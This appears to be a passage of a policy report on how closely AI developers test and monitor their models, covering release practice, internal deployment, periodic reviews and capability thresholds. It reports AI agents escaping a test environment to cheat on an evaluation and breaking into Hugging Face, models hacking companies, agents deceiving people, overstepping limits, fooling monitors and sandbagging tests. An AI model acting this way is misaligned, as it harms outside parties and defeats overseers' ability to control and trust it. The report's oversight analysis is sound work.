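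Companies show a similar pattern. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, studied how drug companies reacted to serious errors. After an error, a company paid more attention to safety, but over time other goals, such as innovation, regained priority and another error became more likely. This is better evidence than a single famous disaster because the researchers could compare many companies over time. Still, they could not assign errors at random, and a company may respond differently when its product can harm people who never chose to use it.

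Engineers can also forget why an old design was safe. Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker (1977) examined four major bridge failures: the Dee in England in 1847, the Tay in Scotland in 1879, Quebec in 1907 and Tacoma Narrows in Washington state in 1940. In each case, designers had extended a type of bridge that had worked well at a smaller scale or in a heavier form, and a factor that had hardly mattered in the earlier bridges brought the new one down. At Tacoma Narrows, the deck was so light and narrow that a moderate wind twisted it apart.

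The failures came 32, 28 and 33 years apart. The engineer Henry Petroski later added to the list the collapses of several steel box-girder bridges around 1970, about 30 years after the last failure. He suggested that the interval might be about the length of an engineer's career, after which a new generation knows the design only as a success.

If major failures happened at random, on average once every 31 years, the chance that four intervals in a row would all last 28 to 33 years would be about 1 in 75,000. But this calculation is valid only if nobody chose the failures with their dates in mind. Many other bridges have fallen, and with enough failures to choose from, someone can find a regular series in almost any century. Including the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio, which collapsed in 1967 and killed 46 people, would break the pattern. The explanation of how success led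 designers to stretch a design is much more convincing than the 30-year cycle, because investigators could check it separately for each bridge.

AI developers change their systems far faster than bridge builders did. If people forget after a certain number of new designs, AI developers might forget within a few years. If people forget because experienced staff retire, AI companies have more time, although high staff turnover could have the same effect.

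### What went with rising scrutiny

The largest increases in scrutiny followed disasters where people could see what had happened and knew which technology was responsible. The number of deaths was not decisive, since Three Mile Island probably killed nobody and still changed the whole American nuclear industry. The cause may be harder to identify with AI, because an attack can be difficult to trace to a particular model.

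A disaster alone is not enough to keep scrutiny high, as NASA showed when it lost *Columbia* 17 years after *Challenger*. Regulators that did not profit from the product were better placed to turn public alarm into lasting checks. The FDA did not sell drugs, and Congress had separated the NRC from the government's promotion of nuclear power several years before Three Mile Island. The MMS, by contrast, collected billions of dollars from the leases whose safety it was supposed to oversee. But independence did not prevent Three Mile Island or stop the NRC from considering the owner's finances at Davis-Besse.

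A legal duty helped because it applied even when nobody was worried. After 1962, every new drug needed evidence from well-controlled trials, whether or not the last one had caused harm. At Macondo, the law required environmental review but let officials exempt the plan for the well. The growth of expedited drug approval shows that exceptions can become more common even under a strong law, so the strength of the duty depends on how strictly its exceptions are limited.

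These cases cannot show which condition mattered most. Drugs and nuclear power had all three conditions, so the effects of each cannot be separated, and public fear of radiation or of harm to babies might explain as much as any of the three. The cases are also all American and famous for a disaster. A fair test would include disasters that changed nothing and technologies that regulators came to check more closely without a disaster.

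The closest AI has come to this pattern so far is the response to the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI added alignment tests before internal use and promised outside evaluators more access. As with Three Mile Island, the incident was visible and the response was quick. But OpenAI chose both measures voluntarily and can weaken them on its own, whereas a nuclear company that stopped cooperating with INPO would still have had NRC inspectors at its plant.

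## When is lighter testing of each release reasonable?

Many software teams release often and check each release only briefly, and the best of them have fewer failures per release than teams that release rarely. An AI company that spends less time testing each model could be following the same method. Whether the method works for AI depends on how closely a new model resembles an ordinary software update.

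### Why software teams release small changes often

If a team saves up 100 changes for one yearly release and something breaks, any of the 100 could be the cause. If it releases them one at a time, it usually has only one change to check, and it can undo that change without losing the other 99. Smaller releases don't necessarily reduce the number of faults. If each change has a 1 percent chance of causing a fault, the team should expect one fault either way, but with small releases it can find and fix that fault faster.

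DORA, a research programme now owned by Google, has surveyed software professionals for over a decade. DORA (2024) statistically grouped respondents whose teams performed similarly. It counts a release as a failure if the release causes trouble after reaching users and the team has to intervene, for instance by undoing it.

| Group | How often they release | Releases that fail | Time to recover | Share of respondents |
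|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day | 5% | Less than an hour | 19% |
| High | Daily to weekly | 20% | Less than a day | 22% |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | 10% | Less than a day | 35% |
| Low | Monthly to every six months | 40% | A week to a month | 25% |

DORA estimates that elite teams release 182 times as often as low performers, with one-eighth the failure rate per release, so they have about 23 times as many failures a year. But they also recover 2,293 times faster, so they spend only about 1 percent as much time recovering. More failures with faster recovery is a good exchange for an online shop, but a bad one for a developer whose worst failure would be irreversible, because the number of failures then matters more than how long each one lasts.

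Medium performers don't fit the pattern, because they released less often than high performers and their releases failed half as often. DORA chose to rank the faster teams higher, but acknowledged that there may be no universal answer to whether speed or fewer failures is better, since that depends on what users expect. Stephens (2024), in *DORA Report 2024*, points out that the order also broke in 2016, when medium performers' releases failed more often than those of low performers.

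The surveys also can't show that releasing more often makes a team safer. They rely on people's own estimates, and good automated tests may let a team release more often and also make its releases fail less.

The link between speed and stability weakened as developers began to write code with AI. In the 2024 survey, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 percent fall in release stability and a 1.5 percent fall in throughput, the rate at which changes reach users. This surprised DORA, because respondents who used AI more also reported better code and faster reviews. Its main explanation was that AI lets people write more code at once, which makes each release larger. It also suggested that the faster reviews may have been less thorough.

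A year later, DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) found that AI adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with more instability. DORA nevertheless called the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because the two groups that did well on both made up nearly 40 percent of the sample. It also tested the argument that instability matters less when a team can fix problems quickly, and found no evidence for it. Unstable releases were still associated with worse products and more burnout.

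Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget (2025) that when there is always pressure to move faster, "stability kind of comes second". DORA's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) advises companies to expect temporary instability when they adopt AI, and to expand testing and approval to handle the extra code. The software evidence therefore supports frequent releases only where checking keeps up with them, so it doesn't support an AI company doubling its releases with the same testing team.

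### How a staged rollout limits harm

Software teams can test each release less partly because they watch it closely once it is in use. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a common method, in which a team sends a small share of its traffic to the new version, compares the results with the old version, and expands the rollout only if the new one does no worse. If a faulty version fails 20 percent of requests but receives only 5 percent of the traffic, 1 percent of all requests fail. If the service handles a million requests an hour and the team takes two hours to notice the fault, 20,000 requests fail instead of 400,000. A rollout like this would probably have spared most of the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed.

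The trial has to be large and long enough to be representative. A team needs about 300,000 requests to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 100,000 requests. Google advises running one trial at a time, so a team that releases daily can't give each version a week. A faster release schedule therefore shortens the trial as well as the tests before release.

Google's calculation assumes that harm is proportional to the traffic exposed. This is true of failed web requests, but not of a model that could help a single attacker do enormous damage. Imagine that 100 of a model's million customers are such attackers, and the developer first gives access to a random 5 percent of customers. The chance that at least one attacker is among them is

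1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4 percent.

Choosing the first users carefully works much better, and Anthropic did this when it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. But trusted partners are unlikely to try what an attacker would. An uneventful trial with them is therefore weak evidence that the model's safeguards would stop a criminal, though it is good evidence that the model works for ordinary customers.

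### Four conditions for testing less

Lighter testing is reasonable when the change is small, faults show quickly, the developer can undo the change, and only limited harm can happen before anyone notices. How well an AI model meets these conditions depends partly on whether the developer hosts it on its own servers or publishes its weights.

| Condition | Hosted model | Model with published weights |
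|---|---|---|
| The change is small | True of some updates, such as a stricter filter, but rarely of a new model | The same |
| Faults show quickly | Yes for errors and needless refusals, often no for hidden misbehaviour or careful misuse | Less often, because the developer can't see how people use their copies |
| The developer can undo it | Mostly, by withdrawing the model | No |
| Harm before detection is bounded | Partly, by limits on users and requests | Only by what the model is able to do |

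An engineer reviewing an ordinary software update can read the lines that changed, but training can alter billions of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights everything the model will do differently. Even a modest gain in test scores can come with new tendencies, as when Claude Opus 4.8 proved easier to hijack than its predecessor.

Customers complain within hours if a model crashes or refuses harmless questions, but more dangerous faults can stay hidden for much longer. Gioino reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had been passing notes to one another for months before they broke into Hugging Face. That happened inside the company, where staff could notice it much more easily than they could in copies running on strangers' computers.

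Withdrawing a hosted model stops customers from misusing it, but someone could still steal the weights, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) notes. A company that has trained a dangerous model therefore has to protect it even if nobody uses it.

A flaw can do far more damage in a model whose weights are published than in one the developer hosts. If criminals use a flaw to do $1 million of damage a day and the developer of a hosted model shuts them out after five days, the damage is $5 million. If the weights are public and criminals keep using them for two years, it is $730 million. A developer that plans to publish weights should therefore spend far more on finding such flaws before release, unless the model adds little to what people can already download, in which case withholding it would prevent little harm.

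A minor update to a hosted model can meet all four conditions, and an AI company that gives every such update a full round of tests is probably wasting its experts' time. A new frontier model is a large change with unfamiliar abilities, so it needs full testing even if the developer could withdraw it within an hour.

### Is release the right moment to test?

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release. Anthropic's staff began using the first version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, according to the July 2026 essay *Beware delaying public deployment*. The public could not use any model of its class until months later, because Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back over its hacking ability. A test just before public release would have come after months of internal use.

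METR argued in 2025 that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before it is released. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens must take precautions long before there is any product to sell, and METR wanted AI to be treated similarly. At a minimum, it wanted companies to test a model for dangerous abilities before staff used it widely. METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary, because it can stop criminals from getting a dangerous tool.

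Events in 2026 strengthened METR's argument. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on one of OpenAI's own evaluations. They had also breached a second company. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off for that test, and its later report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions. Weeks earlier, METR had taken OpenAI's record of catching fairly obvious misbehaviour as a sign that the company would probably notice something worse.

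Anthropic also disclosed that its Claude models had hacked three companies during testing, while running without the monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. In September, OpenAI reported another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

Testers switch safeguards off so that refusals don't hide what a model can do, but this makes the test dangerous. More such tests would have given the models more chances to escape, unless OpenAI had also contained and monitored them better. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing, tighter containment and monitoring would all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

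In comments to reporters, Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, also concluded from these incidents that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how they use the model themselves. A company could thoroughly test the public version, with every safeguard on, while its staff worked for months with a version that had fewer safeguards.

After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." He argued that a smart misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests. He favours earlier access to models, which would benefit Apollo, but the breach supports his claim about misaligned models. The claim is less convincing for misuse, because release is still when millions of people, including criminals, can first use a model, and a jailbreak that works on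 the public version does little harm before then.

### The case against delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that the importance of internal use is a reason to release models sooner. Suppose a company uses a new model to do its AI research, and the model secretly has goals that nobody intended. It could pass those goals on to the stronger model it helps to build, which could do the same with the next one. By the time the company considers releasing a model that could seize power, the goals are already in place, and that model might be able to fake good behaviour in tests or talk people into releasing it. Delaying each public release does not interrupt this process. The same danger arises if a few people inside the company give the model hidden loyalties.

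Delaying public release widens the gap between what the company has and what everyone else knows about. Politicians and the public react to the models they can see, so they may respond too late. Outside safety researchers have only weaker models to study, and a few companies hold more of the power that the best models bring. According to the essay, giving access to selected partners provides only some of the benefits of public release. The essay tentatively recommends against delaying release unless the company also slows development and internal use. It also says Anthropic should probably have released Mythos soon after training, because the risk of catastrophe from a model at that level was quite low.

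The essay treats misuse as a serious objection. Delaying release probably reduces misuse in the short term, when a model first becomes able to help with a biological or computer attack. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, because early release also helps defenders and lets everyone learn what the risks are. Biology and hacking may call for different policies. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against, but a model can refuse dangerous biology questions without hampering many defenders, whereas defenders against hacking often need the same abilities as attackers.

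Another strategy would be to keep public models permanently behind internal ones, so that defenders with early access always had a head start. The essay grants that this might be best for preventing misuse, but it would be expensive and require discipline. If a much stronger model then became public all at once, society could be less prepared than after a series of smaller steps.

According to the essay, plausibly the largest drawback is that rivals can use a public model to speed up their own AI research. Delaying release could also be a useful first step towards slowing internal use.

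The argument is persuasive if the main danger is a misaligned model doing AI research inside a company. Someone who worries more about criminals over the next year should reach nearly the opposite conclusion. The essay's confident claims about Mythos-level models also depend on a judgment about risk that outsiders can't easily check.

This is an argument against delay, and testing doesn't have to delay a release. If outside evaluators had received Mythos Preview on the first day of internal use, they could have had several times the European code's 20 business days before the public got a model of its class. A company that uses a model internally for months and then gives evaluators three days can't blame the short window on the need to release quickly.

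### Reviewing companies instead of releases

A periodic review examines a company at set intervals, regardless of what it releases in between. METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how staff used AI agents.

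METR asked whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It split the question into three parts.

| Question | Main evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, company information | Software projects that take experts days or weeks, if progress was cheap to check; weaker at strategy and stealth |
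| Would they try something harmful? | Public and private incident reports, cheating in METR's own tests | They routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to finish hard tasks; METR knew of no extreme attempts to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios |
| Would anyone stop them? | Details of monitoring at the companies, experiments on the models' written reasoning | Monitoring caught many cases but varied in quality, and could be fooled |

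METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

In one experiment, a METR researcher working inside Anthropic played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. A model that has to reason in writing produces such notes as it works, so METR thought it would be very hard for current models to evade the monitors the same way.

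The Hugging Face breach two months later fitted the finding about motives, since the models overstepped their limits to succeed at a task. It also showed that even when there is good evidence about what monitoring can catch, a company may not have effective monitoring running when it matters.

METR considers periodic reviews much more promising for misalignment than assessments of a single model at its public release. A review can include models that never go on sale, and it isn't tied to a launch date. Evaluators can also examine how a company supervises its agents, which is largely the same from one model to the next, so they don't need to repeat that work for every release. METR has an interest in its own method succeeding, and it made this judgment in a report to its supporters. But its reasons are sound, and the review reached conclusions about internal risk that evaluators could not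 have supported with a week's access to a finished model.

A periodic review still can't replace every check at release. At Anthropic's pace in 2026, about seven releases would come between six-monthly reviews. If a model gained a dangerous new ability just after a review, the ability might go unexamined for half a year. METR's review also focused on what agents might do inside the companies. It did not test whether a customer could get past a particular product's safeguards, and that test is most useful on the version customers will receive.

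A periodic review could replace most of the per-release analysis of a company's monitoring and internal use, as long as the new model was no more capable than those in the review and the company had not weakened its supervision. Each release would still need tests of new abilities and of safeguards against misuse. But METR's review depended on the companies' cooperation, so a company that cut its release tests because of such reviews could decline to take part in the next one.

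### Questions to ask when a company tests less

These questions help to tell a justified reduction from a decline:

- **What prompted the cut?** New evidence about the risk is a good reason. A rival's launch or a fixed release date is not.
- **Where did the checking go?** If the company says it now tests earlier or reviews itself periodically, outsiders should be able to see that it does.
- **How different is this model from the last one that had a full check?** The answer should cover its tendencies, tools and users as well as its test scores.
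- **How soon would anyone notice the fault that the dropped test looked for?** A test for slow or hidden harm is the worst one to drop.
- **How much harm could happen before the company withdrew the model, and could it withdraw every copy?**
- **How long had staff already been using the model?** Months of internal use followed by a few days of outside testing suggest that the company chose the short window.
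- **What result would bring the test back, and who could insist on it?** If only the people responsible for the launch can restore the test, it will probably stay dropped.

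## Can capability thresholds make scrutiny rise with capability?

A company can decide long before a launch how closely it will check a dangerous model. At that point, it has no release date to meet and no series of earlier launches without incident to reassure it. Many leading AI developers have committed to such checks by setting capability thresholds in their safety frameworks.

### How a threshold works

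The developer first defines an ability that could lead to severe harm. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal.

Testing that ability directly would mean attacking real systems, so the developer uses substitutes, such as having the model exploit known software flaws. If the model does badly even on easy tests, the developer can make a rule-out, a finding that the model has not reached the threshold. If it scores well, the developer needs better evidence, for example from experts who work with the model for days, because real attacks are harder than most tests and a good score doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. If that evidence shows that the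 model has reached the threshold, the developer applies stricter safeguards or holds the model back.

Under capability thresholds, scrutiny depends on what models can do. Suppose the easy tests take 200 expert hours per model, and a model that does well on them needs another 2,000. A developer that releases ten models in a year needs 2,000 hours to test them if none does well on the easy tests, and 8,000 if three do.

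### The precedent in aircraft software

Aviation has used a similar system for decades. DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards body RTCA, is the main standard for software in airliners. Engineers work out the worst thing that could happen if the software failed. The worse that outcome, the more objectives the developers must meet. One objective is to show that the tests cover every requirement.

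| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major, with a much heavier workload for the crew and possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

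From level C to level A, the number of objectives rises by 15 percent, but the number that need an independent check rises sixfold. The checker can work for the same company but can't be the person who did the work.

The tests also become more demanding. At level C, they must run every statement in the code. At level B, they must also produce both outcomes of every decision. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts only when three conditions are all true, two tests can produce both outcomes, but level A requires at least four.

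Capability thresholds depend on a correct initial assessment of how dangerous a system is. In 2019, the Seattle Times reported that Boeing's safety analysis had classed an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. Assessing an AI model is harder, because its developer learns what it can do only after training it. If the developer's tests miss a dangerous ability, the model gets the lighter treatment meant for safer models.

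### Three frameworks compared

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with published frameworks before the 2026 revisions. The three frameworks below are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Some details of the last come from ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

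| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Critical Capability Levels, with lower Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
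| What triggers a new assessment | A risk report every three to six months, and extra analysis when a model is significantly more capable or an internal one significantly riskier | A release with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold | Early-warning tests, or a model reaching a tracked level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |

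At all three companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic has some internal checks on that decision: it shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and its board and its trust must approve a report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' models. But it must get an outside review only if its trust requests one, or if a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. In DO-178C, by contrast, the highest level mainly adds more independent checking.

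The companies also differ in what follows when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI promises not to release a "High" model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and it requires such safeguards during the development of a "Critical" model too. Anthropic's policy separates what the whole industry should do from what Anthropic itself plans to do. Anthropic thinks developers of models that could help create novel biological weapons probably need security strong enough to stop most operations by leading state hackers. For its own models, it plans to cover more kinds of use with protections at least as strong as those it has used since 2025, and to advise governments on the threat. Anthropic therefore commits itself to less than it thinks the danger requires when a model crosses that threshold.

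### From fixed steps to judgment

The first frameworks set numerical thresholds for when a company had to test again. They measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in methods. If a company uses three times as much computing power and its methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold.

Anthropic uses ninefold growth a year as an example of a normal pace. At that pace, a trigger set at k times the previous level fires every 12 × ln(k)/ln(9) months.

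| First framework | Trigger for new tests | Interval at ninefold growth a year | Interval if progress doubles, to 81-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Fourfold growth, or every three months | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Twofold growth, or a major breakthrough in methods | 3.8 months | 1.9 months |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Sixfold growth, or three months of fine-tuning progress | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

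The intervals in the table are for the compute triggers alone. Those triggers were useful because faster progress automatically led to more frequent tests. A calendar rule can't do that, but it is easy to check. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished one set of tests three days late, and it could tell because the policy specified a date.

The companies soon loosened both kinds of trigger. Anthropic extended its three-month interval to six months in October 2024. The second version of Google DeepMind's framework, published in February 2025, said only that the company would test regularly. OpenAI dropped its twofold rule in the second version of its framework in April 2025, and Anthropic removed its fourfold rule in February 2026.

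There were good reasons for this change. Effective compute is hard to measure, and better reasoning methods or new tools can make a model much more capable without a large training run. "Significantly more capable" is closer to what matters, but staff could calculate whether effective compute had grown fourfold, and the new test depends on the judgment of someone who may also want the model to launch. Anthropic's risk reports, due at least every six months, are the main fixed requirement left.

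### What raised scrutiny in four cases

Anthropic first used its level 3 safeguards (ASL-3) when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. These safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or similar weapons. In one trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It added filters against dangerous biology questions and protected the model's weights more tightly. The threshold raised scrutiny in this case, but that depended on Anthropic judging its own evidence too weak to rule out that the model had crossed it.

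With Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the tests were again inconclusive, but Anthropic decided the other way. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of a junior researcher working remotely at Anthropic. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which Anthropic would simply have ruled this ability out, so Anthropic relied on judgment, including a survey of 16 employees. None thought that Opus 4.6 could replace such a researcher with the supporting software available then or soon, but some thought it could with powerful enough software.

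Sixteen answers are limited evidence, because even in a random sample, unanimous agreement among 16 people is compatible with about 17 percent of staff disagreeing. The respondents also worked for the company that wanted to launch the model.

Anthropic therefore used its judgment to place Opus 4.6 below the threshold, and the added scrutiny came from an earlier commitment instead. When it released Opus 4.5, Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than that one, to avoid relying on such difficult judgments. This led to a report on Opus 4.6, but Anthropic published it five days after the launch, when customers were already using the model.

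Anthropic also relied on judgment when it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its scaling policy had no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Early signs during training had also led Anthropic to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before staff could use the model widely. The July version of the policy still has no hacking threshold, so similar caution with the next model would again depend on Anthropic's managers.

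GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a threshold raising scrutiny. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. By then, Astra had built an attack that broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer. In a test on recently disclosed flaws, it had also found and used two previously unknown ones.

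These measures were expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covered. The threshold was not the only reason for the measures, though. The break-in at Hugging Face had already led OpenAI to pause some training for two weeks and tighten its controls, so the company might have taken some of the later steps anyway.

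OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, and Apollo Research had only three days to test it. The threshold led to more checking and stronger safeguards inside the company, but it did not guarantee outside testers more time. A developer could fix this by promising in advance, say, 20 business days of outside testing for a model near a threshold.

### How thresholds fail

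A threshold is useful only if developers can test which side of it a model is on. Once models score at or near the maximum on the tests, the developer can no longer use them to rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of exploiting browser flaws, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws were in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recent ones. It also retired the tests it had used to identify the lower "High" level of hacking ability.

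Scores can also depend on how testers treat refusals. One of OpenAI's biology tests covers practical knowledge that people normally learn in a laboratory, and its warning line is 80 percent. Astra scored 63 percent when refusals counted as wrong and 90 percent when they counted as right. The true figure is somewhere between, so the test can't show whether Astra is above the line. OpenAI reports both scores and is considering retiring the test.

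If a model recognises a test of behaviour, that alone can undermine the test, as Apollo found with Opus 4.6. To undermine a test of ability, the model would also have to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Current models show little sign of doing this to avoid a threshold. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being detected, but this doesn't show that it would do so without being pushed.

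Developers can look for sandbagging inside the model. Anthropic searched Opus 4.6 for internal activity linked to the idea of being tested, suppressed it, and repeated several tests, including one on biology. If scores had jumped, the model might have been holding back in the original tests. The method works only if researchers have found the right activity to suppress, so finding no jump is reassuring but far from conclusive.

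A threshold can also be set in the wrong place. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, described the "High" level for hacking as vague and "Critical" as seemingly extremely high. Astra reached "Critical" less than 17 months after OpenAI published that version. But models that OpenAI had never rated "Critical" had already broken into another company, Hugging Face, in an attack that did not involve Astra. And because "Critical" is the highest level, a later model that is much better at hacking than Astra will not trigger anything stricter. OpenAI said in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

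Finally, the developer can change the thresholds. Anthropic dropped its junior-researcher threshold less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, which had approached it. It now has a lower threshold for misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems, and believes several older models had already passed it. Its threshold for automated research is much higher. Either a model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or the pace of AI progress must double for reasons that plausibly include automation.

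The company also changed its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic conceded in April that, under a literal reading of the old wording, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave attackers "significant help" because they made people more productive in general. It said it would probably revise the wording. A model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The new version is stricter in another respect, because it covers weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19, while the old one covered only far worse ones.

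Some of Anthropic's new threshold definitions describe the danger better than the old ones did, and the changes were not simply a loosening. But when a company redefines a threshold just as its models reach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company is improving the threshold or avoiding it. Anthropic could reduce suspicion by applying both the old and new wording to its next model and publishing both results.

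### How much testing has to grow

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how tests can miss a threshold. They place all models on a single scale of danger, y. The detection rate, r(y), describes how good the tests are at each point on the scale. Over a short stretch of the scale, dy, the tests detect the danger with probability r(y)dy, so they miss it with probability 1 − r(y)dy. Multiplying these probabilities from the threshold y* up to the model's true level y gives the chance that every test misses it:

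P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y.

In their illustration, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is at 5. If the detection rate is 0.5 everywhere, the tests have about an 8 percent chance of missing a model that reaches 10. If the rate is 2, they almost never miss it.

Now suppose that evaluators lack the resources to build good tests for dangers above 6, and the detection rate there drops to 0.1. The chance of a miss rises to 41 percent for the weaker tests and 9 percent for the stronger ones. If the threshold is at 8, where testing is poor, the chance is 82 percent for both. Good tests of weaker abilities don't help there, because they can't show whether the model has passed 8.

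Bova and colleagues assume that the same effort produces the same detection rate at every level. But tests of more dangerous abilities often cost more, as EquiStamp found when it priced unpublished software flaws. Suppose the cost doubles with each level, and a developer starts with a detection rate of 3. The table shows the chance of missing a danger that spans one level.

| Danger level | Detection rate on a fixed budget | Chance of a miss | Budget needed to keep the chance at 5% |
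|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5% | 1 times the original |
| 2 | 1.5 | 22% | 2 times |
| 3 | 0.75 | 47% | 4 times |
| 4 | 0.375 | 69% | 8 times |

Testing can get worse even if the developer doesn't cut its budget. If models move up a capability level twice as fast, the developer has half the time to build each new set of tests.

Bova and colleagues also simulated what happens when competition reduces spending on new tests. Early spending keeps estimates of danger accurate for a while, but the error grows quickly once models overtake the tests. This early accuracy could therefore mislead people into thinking they understand the danger. The researchers recommend funding tests for today's most capable models and for much more dangerous ones at the same time. A developer that starts late has to spend more in less time, with less information about how fast the danger is growing.

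These numbers are invented, and the researchers say real detection rates are hard to estimate. The calculation also assumes that there are no false alarms and that each new test has an independent chance of detection. Sandbagging would break the second assumption, because an AI model that hides an ability in one test would probably hide it in the others. If there is a 10 percent chance that a model hides an ability in every test of a given kind, adding more of those tests can't bring the chance of a miss below 10 percent. Developers would need other kinds of evidence, such as tests on versions of the model trained to show their full ability.

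### Three repairs

One fix is to compare each new model with the last one that had a full assessment. Anthropic's policy partly does this, but a numerical threshold would be easier to enforce than the policy's phrase "significantly more capable". Anthropic already tracks its models on a combined index of test scores, and it could require a full assessment after a fixed rise in that index. It would need separate triggers for hacking and biology, because a combined score can hide a jump in one area.

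A developer can also use a safety margin, which means acting before a model reaches the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a score of 80, models can gain 10 points before the next full assessment, and testers may underestimate a model by 8 points. The developer should then act when a model scores 62. The 8-point allowance for underestimation may be too small, given how much an experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's result on one research task.

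Google DeepMind has something like a margin. It uses early-warning tests, and in April 2026 it added tracked levels, which trigger a proportionate assessment before a model reaches a critical level, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. OpenAI's biology results show what a margin could change. One test measures how well a model predicts which altered versions of a virus used in gene therapy will assemble properly. OpenAI provisionally set the "Critical" threshold at 0.600, and Astra scored 0.528. With a 15 percent margin, Astra would have crossed the 0.51 threshold for further checks. Astra fell much further short on three newer tests, so the extra checks might well have found nothing. If a margin often triggers checks that find nothing, the developer will be tempted to shrink it.

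The last repair is to treat a threshold as crossed whenever the developer can't rule it out, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra. This puts the burden of proof on the company, much as the 1962 drug law did. Suppose stricter safeguards cost $50 million and would prevent a $5 billion loss if the model has crossed the threshold. They are worth the cost if there is more than a 1 percent chance that it has, so a developer that waits until crossing seems likely acts far too late.

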